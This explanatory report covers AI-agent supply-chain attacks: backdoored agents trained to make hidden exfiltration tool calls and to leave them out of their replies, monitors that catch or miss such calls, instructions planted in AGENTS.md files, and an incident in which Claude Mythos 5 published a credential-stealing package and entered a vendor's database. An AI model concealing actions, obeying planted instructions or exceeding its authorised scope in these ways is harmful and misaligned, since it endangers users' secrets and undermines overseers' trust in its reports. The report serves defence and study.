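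The long delay between poisoning and use works against the attacker. The web address or package name has to be in the documents before pretraining begins, and it must still work when people use the finished model, perhaps a year later. In the meantime, a registry can remove the package, or a hosting company can shut down the server. An attacker who registers the package only after the model's release would fail the check for packages newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. Registering a harmless version early and replacing it later would avoid that problem, but the new version would still have to pass any waiting period.

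Hu and colleagues recommend that developers select their training data more carefully, but they consider controls on the agent's actions more practical because nobody can guarantee clean data. A company would have to rename its own folders to remove the natural trigger from its machines. It can instead run its agents in a sandbox and require approval for any command that downloads and runs code. Both measures work even if nobody knows what the trigger is.

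## An agent that adds a hidden tool call, and the tests that caught it

The attacker in the pretraining experiment could only plant documents and hope that a developer would collect them. A model's publisher has much more control because it chooses the training data and can test the backdoor before release. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents as a malicious publisher might, then tried four ways of detecting the tampering.

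### What the user sees and what the agent does

Suppose a developer downloads an open model because it scores well on benchmarks and lets it run shell commands. The developer approves each command at first, but after a few weeks of correct results switches to automatic approval and reads only the agent's summaries.

Once the date in the system prompt reaches 2026, the agent makes an extra tool call that uploads the machine's environment variables to online storage controlled by the attacker. Environment variables are settings that programs read from the operating system, and they often include passwords and access keys. The agent still does the requested work and doesn't mention the upload in its reply.

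Training on replies that didn't mention the upload was enough to teach the model to leave it out. The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks, and made two versions of each. The clean version had a date before 2026, while the poisoned version had a date in 2026 and the extra call. The assistant's later replies were the same in both, so they never mentioned the upload. When the researchers gave the original model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses.

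They fine-tuned two open Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on 3,181 clean and 3,181 poisoned conversations. This took 25 to 30 minutes on four GPUs. For comparison, they fine-tuned a clean model of each size on only the clean conversations. They also trained copies of the poisoned models with reinforcement learning, which did not make the attack noticeably more reliable. The table gives the range across all three poisoned versions of each size, tested on 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without it.

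| | Clean, 4 billion | Poisoned, 4 billion | Clean, 8 billion | Poisoned, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious call with the trigger | 0% | 99.6% to 99.7% | 0% | 99.7% to 99.9% |
| Malicious call without the trigger | 0% | 0% to 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| Replies that mention the malicious call | none made | 0% | none made | 0% |
| Correct tool call on ordinary requests | 87.7% | 88.0% to 88.7% | 87.5% | 89.0% to 89.7% |
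| Average on 18 benchmarks | 44.9% | 45.5% to 46.2% | 56.0% | 55.4% to 56.1% |

The original models averaged 52.1% and 55.5% on the same 18 benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. A user could notice that the smaller poisoned model had become worse, but the clean model of the same size lost slightly more, so the drop comes from the fine-tuning, not the poison. Clean and poisoned models differed widely on some individual benchmarks. On one coding benchmark, the smaller clean model scored 11.1% and the poisoned one 30.0%. Chance may explain such gaps, because the study trained only one clean model of each size. Few users would treat a higher coding score as a warning anyway.

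A date is an unusually broad trigger because it affects every user at once, while someone who tests the model in 2025 sees nothing wrong. Testers can easily find this backdoor by changing the date in the system prompt, but the researchers point out that the trigger could instead be any other condition the model can read, such as a region or an account name.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, stresses that the harm depends on the agent's tools and permissions. A backdoored model on a machine without network access can't send anything out. As of August 5, 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of a complete attack in which behaviour hidden in advance later caused destruction across many agents.

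### How much poisoned data the backdoor needed

Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean conversations to find out how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model made the malicious call in at least 90% of triggered requests. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but it became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data predicted the outcome poorly, so adding clean examples is not a reliable defence. Each run went through its data twice, so runs with more examples also trained for longer. With more training, fewer than 750 poisoned examples might be enough.

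Chance also affected the results: four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses were almost the same, so a company that unknowingly fine-tunes on poisoned data can't tell from the loss whether a backdoor has formed.

The clean examples taught the model to leave out the malicious call when the trigger was absent. Among the runs that installed the backdoor, 36 used at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of the resulting models made the call in at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Another 27 runs used more poisoned examples than clean ones, and only seven of those models stayed below 2%.

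This leak helps defenders because it exposes the malicious call to people who don't know the trigger. Backdoored models trained on 1,591 clean examples had a median leak rate of 13%. At that rate, the chance that the call appears at least once in 50 ordinary tests is

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.999

With 3,181 clean examples, the median was 0.3%, and the same 50 tests would reveal the call only 14% of the time. In either case, the tester has to read the tool calls, since the replies don't mention them. A careful publisher can avoid the leak by generating more clean conversations, so the tests would mainly catch careless attackers.

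Two earlier studies also fine-tuned agents on poisoned examples. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) trained agents to carry out an attacker's operation, such as downloading and running a malicious file, when they encountered a trigger. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to send users' private data to an outside server, and needed far less poisoned data than *BadAgent*.

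| Experiment | Poisoned share of the fine-tuning data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *BadAgent* | 50% | 85% to 100% |
| *Malice in Agentland*, customer-service tools | 2.5% (100 examples) | 97.1% |
| *Malice in Agentland*, web browsing | 1% (454 examples) | 99.1% |
| *SilentCall*, main experiment | 50% (3,181 examples) | 99.6% to 99.9% |

The 50% poisoning level for *BadAgent* is uncertain because the paper gives that figure in its text but lists some of the same results under 100% in a table. At the lowest level the researchers tried, which they call 20%, the attack succeeded on operating-system tasks 35% of the time with one fine-tuning method and 100% with another. Further fine-tuning on clean data left the attack's success rate at 90% or more.

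Boisvert and colleagues also found a sharp but much lower threshold. In the customer-service tests, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of about 1%, and 100 gave 97.1%. Their trigger was a distinctive passage of text, whereas the trigger in *SilentCall* was a single number in a date, which may be harder to learn. The models and training methods also differed, so anyone who screens training data can't rely on either threshold as the minimum number of poisoned examples an attack needs.

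Their study also shows how an outsider could poison the training data. Developers often have a large agent perform tasks and then train a smaller one on the recordings. The researchers hid instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that the large agent used. When the smaller agents encountered the same instructions after training, they leaked data in 91.65% of the web tests, up from 41% before training, and in all of the customer-service tests, up from 17%.

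### Inspecting each tool call before it runs

The most practical of the four detection methods is a monitor, built by Pallakonda and colleagues, that examines each tool call before the agent's software carries it out. It needs no access to the model's weights, so anyone who runs an agent can use it.

The monitor works in two stages. A small classifier with 66 million weights reads only the tool call and rates it safe, warning or critical. Critical calls go to a language model, the judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The researchers tested the monitor on 3,181 malicious calls and 6,826 legitimate ones.

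| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |

They recommend the version with Qwen3.5-2B, which runs locally. The smallest judge missed two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged. In both conversations the user had asked about access keys for online storage, so the upload looked like part of the task.

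The delays would probably be shorter in ordinary use. Nearly a third of the calls in the test were malicious, and all of those went to the judge. If almost all calls are legitimate, only about one in six goes to the judge, and the average delay with Qwen3.5-2B falls to roughly 0.2 seconds.

False alarms are a more serious cost. At a rate of 1.73%, the monitor wrongly flags about 3.5 of every 200 legitimate calls:

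200 × 0.0173 = 3.46

If a task takes 20 calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a harmless task is

1 − (1 − 0.0173)²⁰ ≈ 0.29

or 29%. A developer who meets several false alarms a day may start to dismiss them unread, much as the developer in the scenario stopped reviewing commands. The judge's explanations are not always a good guide either. Qwen3.5-2B blocked one malicious call correctly but justified the decision with an address that was not in the call.

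The test's main limit is that all 3,181 malicious calls carried the same payload, a command that sends all of a machine's environment variables to outside storage. The 100% detection rate shows that the monitor flagged this command in thousands of different conversations, but it gives little evidence about other payloads. This one was also conspicuous, because such a command has few innocent uses.

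Monitors did much worse in *Malice in Agentland*, where the agents leaked data through tools that resembled ordinary business functions. With either of two general-purpose safety monitors running, the attack still succeeded in every customer-service test and in 85% to 93% of the web tests. Boisvert and colleagues argue that a monitor has to consider the whole interaction, because whether an action is proper or theft can depend on the conversation. The judge in *SilentCall* reads the conversation, but only for calls the classifier has already rated critical.

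Another kind of monitor looks for unusual patterns across a whole task, such as odd timing or tool sequences. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, found that such detectors were 92.7% accurate on the model they were trained on but 49.2% accurate on other models, no better than guessing.

### Provoking the call at high temperature

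Anyone who has the weights can also test a model before using it. At a high temperature, a backdoored model's output varies more and sometimes includes the malicious call even without the trigger. At the highest setting Pallakonda and colleagues tried, the six poisoned models made the call in 2.06% to 4.12% of ordinary requests, while the clean models never made it in 12,000 trials. The researchers flagged any model that made the call in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials, which separated all the poisoned models from the clean ones.

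The researchers got this result by searching the output for the text of their own payload, which a real tester would not have. They suggest using the monitor's classifier instead but did not test that. On its own, the classifier flags 16.35% of legitimate calls, so a leak of 2% to 4% would be hard to distinguish from the false alarms. A tester might still find it by counting similar flagged calls, because the leaked calls are nearly identical while the false alarms come from hundreds of different commands.

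The same approach might reveal a hostile package. A tester could give the model many ordinary setup requests at a high temperature and look for an unfamiliar package name that keeps appearing. High temperatures probably also produce more hallucinated names, so the tester would need to run the original model for comparison.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding the trigger itself, which produces inputs close to the trigger without setting off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", the method ranked strings such as "deploy" first. That would give a tester a useful lead, but the experiments covered models that produce unwanted text, not agents that make tool calls.

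### Comparing the weights with those of a clean model

A model hub could compare a new model's weights with those of the original it came from. Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so the hub also needs a clean model fine-tuned in the same way, to know how much change to expect. For each table of weights, Pallakonda and colleagues calculated

D = max |F₁(x) − F₀(x)|

where F₁(x) is the share of the fine-tuned model's weights that are no larger than x, and F₀(x) is the same share for the original. D is zero if the two sets of weights have the same distribution. The largest D in the poisoned model was 2.20 times that in the clean model at 4 billion weights, and 1.46 times at 8 billion.

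Part of this difference arose because the poisoned models had twice as much data and trained for twice as many steps. When the researchers compared the models after about 200 steps each, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25, the second of which is below the study's warning level of 1.3. Even this comparison may overstate how well the method works. The training schedule made updates smaller over time, and at step 200 the clean model had finished its schedule while the poisoned one was only halfway through. A second measure, based on the models' internal activity, separated the larger clean and poisoned models but hardly distinguished the smaller ones.

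The audit also requires information that a publisher can withhold or misstate. The researchers trained their clean models on the same conversations the attacker used, without the poison. A hub would have to find similar data and trust the publisher's account of the training settings, and nobody has measured how much mismatch the audit tolerates. A different weight-based detector failed for a related reason in *Malice in Agentland*. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% to 100% of harmless tasks, because the data that defined normal behaviour differed from the tasks in the test.

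### Why alignment benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor

The fourth method compared the models' scores on four benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias and unnecessary refusals, because poisoning might damage a model's general behaviour. The scores did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones. The larger poisoned model scored 55.6% on the truthfulness test, and its clean counterpart 55.3%. On the refusal test, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones at both sizes. The biggest gap was on a bias test, where the larger poisoned model scored 84.6% and the clean one 92.3%, but the smaller models showed no similar difference.

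These benchmarks failed because, like other ordinary tests, they do not check for behaviour that depends on a trigger. They also score written answers, so they would provide little evidence of an extra tool call even if one occurred. A suitable test would run the same agent tasks under many conditions, such as different dates, users and tools, and record every call. If only the date changes between two runs and a new upload appears, the tester has found the backdoor without guessing the payload.

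### Would a monitor flag an installation?

The upload in *SilentCall* was unrelated to the user's request, which gave the judge a reason to block it. But an agent that installs an attacker's charting package instead of the usual one makes no extra call, and it can truthfully report that it installed a charting package.

Nobody has tested the monitor on such a case, but its design suggests that it would let the package through. The classifier learned to rate a call critical if it matches a known kind of attack, such as stealing passwords or contacting an attacker's server. An ordinary install command shows neither. If the classifier did pass the command on, the judge would check whether it serves the request, and installing a charting package does. Qwen3.5-2B also mistakenly flagged legitimate commands that used internal package indexes or logged in to a registry. The monitor could therefore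 interrupt a company that installs vetted packages from its own mirror, yet allow a hostile package from a public registry.

Flagging every installation would not solve the problem, because coding agents routinely install packages. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found that some scanners treat install commands as signs of malicious intent. One flagged the official install command for SDKMAN, a tool for managing software development kits, because someone might compromise the download source. According to the study, the command alone seldom shows whether the code behind it is malicious. Products already have to balance false alarms against missed attacks. Anthropic uses a classifier to screen actions in Claude Code's auto mode, but Willison pointed out in March 2026 that the default rules let the agent install whatever a project's requirements.txt lists.

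A more useful monitor would examine the package that the command names. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes a hook that does this for Python. It intercepts pip install commands before they run, compares each package name with those of popular packages, and warns if a package first appeared less than 30 days ago. It also checks requirements files for lines that redirect the installer to another registry. If it finds a problem, it blocks the command and returns the reason to the agent.

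Like a waiting period, this hook would stop many newly registered packages but could miss a malicious one that has been in the registry for months. It also checks only pip install commands. If an agent writes a program that runs the installer, as in *AKRASIA*, the hook receives only the command to run that program.

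## When a suggestion becomes an installation: two incidents of 2026

Most of the attacks described so far were experiments. In 2026, two incidents involving AI agents and hostile packages reached real machines. In one, an agent published a hostile package during a test, and automated systems installed it. In the other, a planted file led a coding agent to try to install a package on a company's computer.

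### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes one such exercise with Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercise, even though the prompt stated that it had none.

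The model found a setup document for new developers among the fictional company's files. Its instructions included a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Anthropic's longer assessment, released in September, adds that, according to this document, one of the company's simulated users installed the package periodically. The model decided to register the name and publish a package that would collect login details from any machine that installed it.

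Opening a PyPI account took up most of the run. The model needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It looked for a free number, then tried and failed to find money to pay for one. It finally found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It had settled on its plan by action 69 and published the package around action 1,400 of 1,881. PyPI's barriers delayed the attack but did not prevent it, and a person who already had an email address would have faced few of them.

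The model published one package, in three versions. PyPI's security systems removed it within about an hour, but by then 15 machines outside the test had installed it and run its code. In July, Anthropic identified one of them as a security company's scanner. By September, it believed all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database. The model was preparing a second malicious package when the session timed out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave no date for the incident, saying only that the earliest of those it disclosed in July dated back to April.

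### Unclaimed names and automatic installation

The name of the missing package came from a document, not from a model's mistake, but the weakness is otherwise the same one that slopsquatting exploits. A team can check for it by confirming that every package named in its setup guides and scripts exists and comes from the expected publisher.

The 15 installations are also a reason to interpret download counts cautiously. If Anthropic is right about the scanners, no developer installed the package, so a new package with a few dozen downloads may have no victims among ordinary users. Automatic installation was still dangerous for one malware-detection company, whose scanner, Anthropic believes, treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

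These incidents did not require anyone to poison the model. The model kept describing the internet as simulated despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic searched the model's training for a cause of its biased reasoning and found no single one. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but in September it called the model's behaviour misaligned.

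Researchers reran the model from just before it committed to the upload. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of reruns with or without these signs. Only an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet stopped every upload by the original route. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

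### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes an AGENTS.md file found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained an instruction to install a malicious npm package. A coding agent running in that folder read the file and tried to install the package. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

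The real package ran once, in an isolated virtual machine that Forever Security used for testing. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of test attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. Codex refuses a short request to install such a package, but it followed the same request when it appeared inside a long, dull document.

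It is unclear what the package would have done on the customer's computer. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the package belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows systems, but the planted instructions relied on a tool that exists only on macOS.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed that a website can save a file with a chosen name and content to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default and show a notification, while Brave asks the user first. A package already installed can also plant such a file. NVIDIA describes a compromised Go library that writes a malicious AGENTS.md when it detects that Codex is running.

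Forever Security also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. The figure seems to count companies, so a company with thousands of employees could be counted even if only one of them does this. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks widespread.

### What Codex and Claude Code allow

According to Markovic, Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. This rule suits a project folder, where only the team changes the files, but works poorly for Downloads because websites can add files there.

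In the attack on Codex, the agent first changed its own settings. These apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would have run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

Claude Code normally asks a person to approve this kind of settings change and often refuses suspicious ones. Forever Security wrote a separate file for Claude Code that presented a harmful change as part of a company's network setup. In about 50% of the tests, Claude Code made the change and then sent the user's login token, which keeps the user signed in, to a server the researchers controlled. This attack installed no package, so the 50% and the 90% measure different things and are weak evidence about which product is safer, although the researchers found Claude much harder to fool.

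Both products can now read the same file. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that since September 2026 Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md. The simplest precaution is to start agents only in project folders.

### Five conditions that turn text into running code

A package name in a document is harmless until something acts on it. In both incidents, the danger depended on what the machines could do without human approval.

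| Condition | PyPI incident | Planted instruction file | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shell, or another way to run commands | The scanners ran the installer automatically. | The agent could run an install command. | Sandbox |
| Network access | The scanners could reach PyPI and the server that collected the credentials. | The agent could reach outside servers. | Approved-package proxy, with other routes blocked |
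| Approval without review | No person examined the package before each installation. | The agent accepted the file as guidance because of the folder it was in. | Human approval, a delay for new releases, lockfiles |
| Code that runs at installation | The hidden code ran when the scanners installed the package. | Installation led to running malware in Forever Security's test. | Disabled install scripts |
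| Credentials within reach | One scanner leaked its credentials. | Later Codex sessions would have run the attacker's command with the user's files and keys nearby. | Sandbox without secrets |

In the exposure product, a shell, network access and approval without review raise i, the chance that someone or something installs the package. Running code during installation raises r, the chance that the package's code runs. Credentials affect neither, but they largely determine what an attacker gains from each machine. Google Cloud observes that agents often have access to local files, command execution and external services, so many agents meet several of these conditions from the start.

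Removing an agent's shell access does not by itself prevent installations, because an agent that can only edit files can still add a package to the manifest, and an automated build may install it minutes later.

### An approved-package proxy

An approved-package proxy, like the internal mirror described earlier, supplies only packages the team has vetted. It would have blocked the package in the Codex case and would protect a company whose setup guide contains an unclaimed package name. It does not help a malware scanner, which has to install packages that nobody has approved.

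The proxy has to cover transitive dependencies and specific versions as well as package names. ReversingLabs describes an npm package that seemed legitimate but added a malicious dependency in version 1.0.2. If a reviewer had approved the first version and the proxy then accepted every later one, the malware would have got in.

The main drawback is the work of vetting packages. The proxy is also one more piece of software to secure. Willison reports that in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, an agent found a previously unknown vulnerability in its test environment's package proxy. A team therefore has to keep the proxy updated and give it as few permissions as possible.

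### A delay before accepting new releases

The PyPI incident is good evidence for a waiting period. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, so an installer that refused releases less than 24 hours old would never have fetched it.

Popular packages show the same pattern on a larger scale. PyPI (2026) reports on malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. The first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the release 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. It estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, that would be

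1,700 × 152 × 0.4 ≈ 103,000

installations during the attack, or about 129,000 at the higher share. A delay of one day would have prevented them.

The PyPI incident suggests that malware would still be discovered if ordinary users all waited before installing new packages. Security vendors installed and examined the package within an hour, apparently before any ordinary user had installed it.

A seven-day delay would not have helped in the Codex case, because the package had gone unnoticed for roughly two years. Arghire (2026) reports in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* that the package's publishers had released eight malicious packages since August 2023. A check against a database of known malware would have caught the package once researchers had identified it.

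The delay also has to apply to each release, because an old package can turn malicious. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* describes an npm package that began as a harmless add-on for Codex and later stole users' login tokens. However, a delay also makes security fixes arrive late.

### Lockfiles with hashes

A lockfile would not have stopped either incident, because both involved a first installation. In the LiteLLM attack, however, projects pinned to an older version did not fetch the malicious release.

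Such releases do not always require stolen passwords. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing, which lets authors release packages directly from a code repository. Trusted Publishing identified the authorised repository by its name, not its permanent ID, so someone who obtained an abandoned name might have been able to publish under it. The flaw affected more than 1,500 packages with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub fixed it on October 2, 2026, almost four months after the security company Bloom Security reported it.

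Recording hashes in a lockfile gives protection that fixing version numbers alone does not. A PyPI release can contain several files, and until recently an attacker with a stolen publishing key could have added a new file to a years-old release. A project that fixed only the version might then have installed that file. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and its maintainers know of no case of this happening. A lockfile with hashes would also block a file added during the first 14 days.

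Lockfiles cost little to create, but somebody has to update them and review the changes.

### Disabled install scripts

Attackers commonly use install scripts to start malicious code. OSV's *MAL-2026-10399* (2026), a database record from July, describes an npm package that imitated Codex and listed the real Codex as a dependency to look legitimate. Its install script downloaded another program that matched the victim's operating system. The default that npm introduced that month would have kept this script from running.

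Few npm packages declare such scripts, so the main cost is approving exceptions, such as packages that compile part of their code during installation.

Attackers have adapted by avoiding install scripts. *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes malware that instead ran when a program used the package, which had been downloaded millions of times. Coding agents often run a project's tests right after installing a package, so they may use it almost immediately. Disabling install scripts therefore protects agents less than it protects people who install packages and leave them unused.

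### A sandbox without secrets

A sandbox limits the damage when every earlier check has failed. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a compromised release of a genuine package that searched for cloud credentials and published copies of itself across three registries. The release carried valid provenance, a signed record of its build, so it would have passed a provenance check. In a sandbox that held no credentials, it would have found none to steal or to use for publishing copies of itself.

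The scanner that leaked its credentials in the PyPI incident shows why a sandbox has to contain no working credentials and prevent code from sending data out. According to Anthropic, the security vendors ran the package in sandboxed environments, but one of these evidently held working credentials and allowed the package to send them out.

An agent's own login token is one of the secrets to keep out of the sandbox. Willison recommends an external sandbox, where the agent runs outside and the commands it issues run inside. A hostile package then runs in the sandbox, which doesn't need to contain the token.

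An agent can write a chart without secrets, but it may need them to test a payment system or release a new version. For such work, a team can issue short-lived keys that each work for only one task. The team also has to test the sandbox from the inside before an agent starts, for example by trying to reach an outside website. Anthropic acknowledges that checking all routes to the internet in advance would have helped reveal the fault in its exercise.

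### Human approval of new dependencies

A person can notice that an unfamiliar package makes no sense for a project, which a registry cannot know. The difficulty is volume. Bloom Security's figures, which Adebayo reports, put the number of packages that agents install at about 70 a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's machine. If each review took five minutes, a developer with 350 would spend

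350 × 5 / 60 ≈ 29 hours

a month on them. Few people would do this carefully. If nine in ten were packages the team had already approved, 35 would remain, and reviewing them would take about three hours. Human approval is therefore much more practical in combination with a list of approved packages, because reviewers see only the additions. Bloom Security sells protection against such risks, so its figures may be on the high side for an average company.

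### Why the agent must not control its own restrictions

The planted file in the Codex case also contained an instruction to start a second Codex session with approvals and the sandbox switched off. A restriction offers little protection against such instructions if the agent can remove it. The approval rule, the proxy address and the sandbox settings should be stored where the agent has no write permission.

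Written rules are weak protection. Anthropic added a reminder to the PyPI transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The experiment concerned attacks on outside systems, but a rule against unapproved packages could lose its effect in the same way if it were placed at the start of a long session.

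Tool-call monitors help, though they can fail for related reasons. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. A different kind of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A proxy that checks a package name against a list does not use the model's explanation.

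### One install request through the controls

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a chart of monthly sales, and a tampered instruction file recommends package X, which an attacker published yesterday. The team uses all six controls, and at each step we assume that the previous control has failed.

1. The agent requests permission to add X. The reviewer could ask why the project needs an unknown charting package, but is busy and approves it.
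2. The installer asks the proxy for X. The proxy would normally refuse, but the reviewer's approval has added X to the list.
3. The proxy finds that the release is one day old and refuses it, because the team waits seven days. X stays in the registry unnoticed, and the agent tries again a week later.
4. The installer downloads X and records its hash in the lockfile. This does not stop X, but the attacker can no longer replace the file with a different one.
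5. The installer unpacks X without running its scripts, so the hostile code does not start yet.
6. The agent runs the project's tests, which import X. The code starts inside the sandbox, finds no passwords and fails to reach the attacker's server.

X is still dangerous after the sixth step because it is part of the project. Its code will run again on the developer's own machine or on the company's web server, where it may find real secrets. The sandbox gives the team time to discover X, which is more likely if someone investigates the blocked connection, but the team still has to remove X before release.

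Other hostile packages would meet different obstacles:

| Control | Malware that has been in the registry for two years | Hostile new release of an approved package |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Works only if the reviewer looks beyond the package's age and downloads | Does not apply, because the dependency is not new |
| Approved-package proxy | Blocks it | Blocks it only if the list fixes versions |
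| Seven-day delay | Does not block it | Blocks it for the first week |
| Lockfile with hashes | Does not block a first installation | Blocks it until someone updates the lockfile |
| Disabled install scripts | Postpones the code until a program uses the package | Postpones the code until a program uses the package |
| Sandbox without secrets | Limits what it can steal during development | Limits what it can steal during development |
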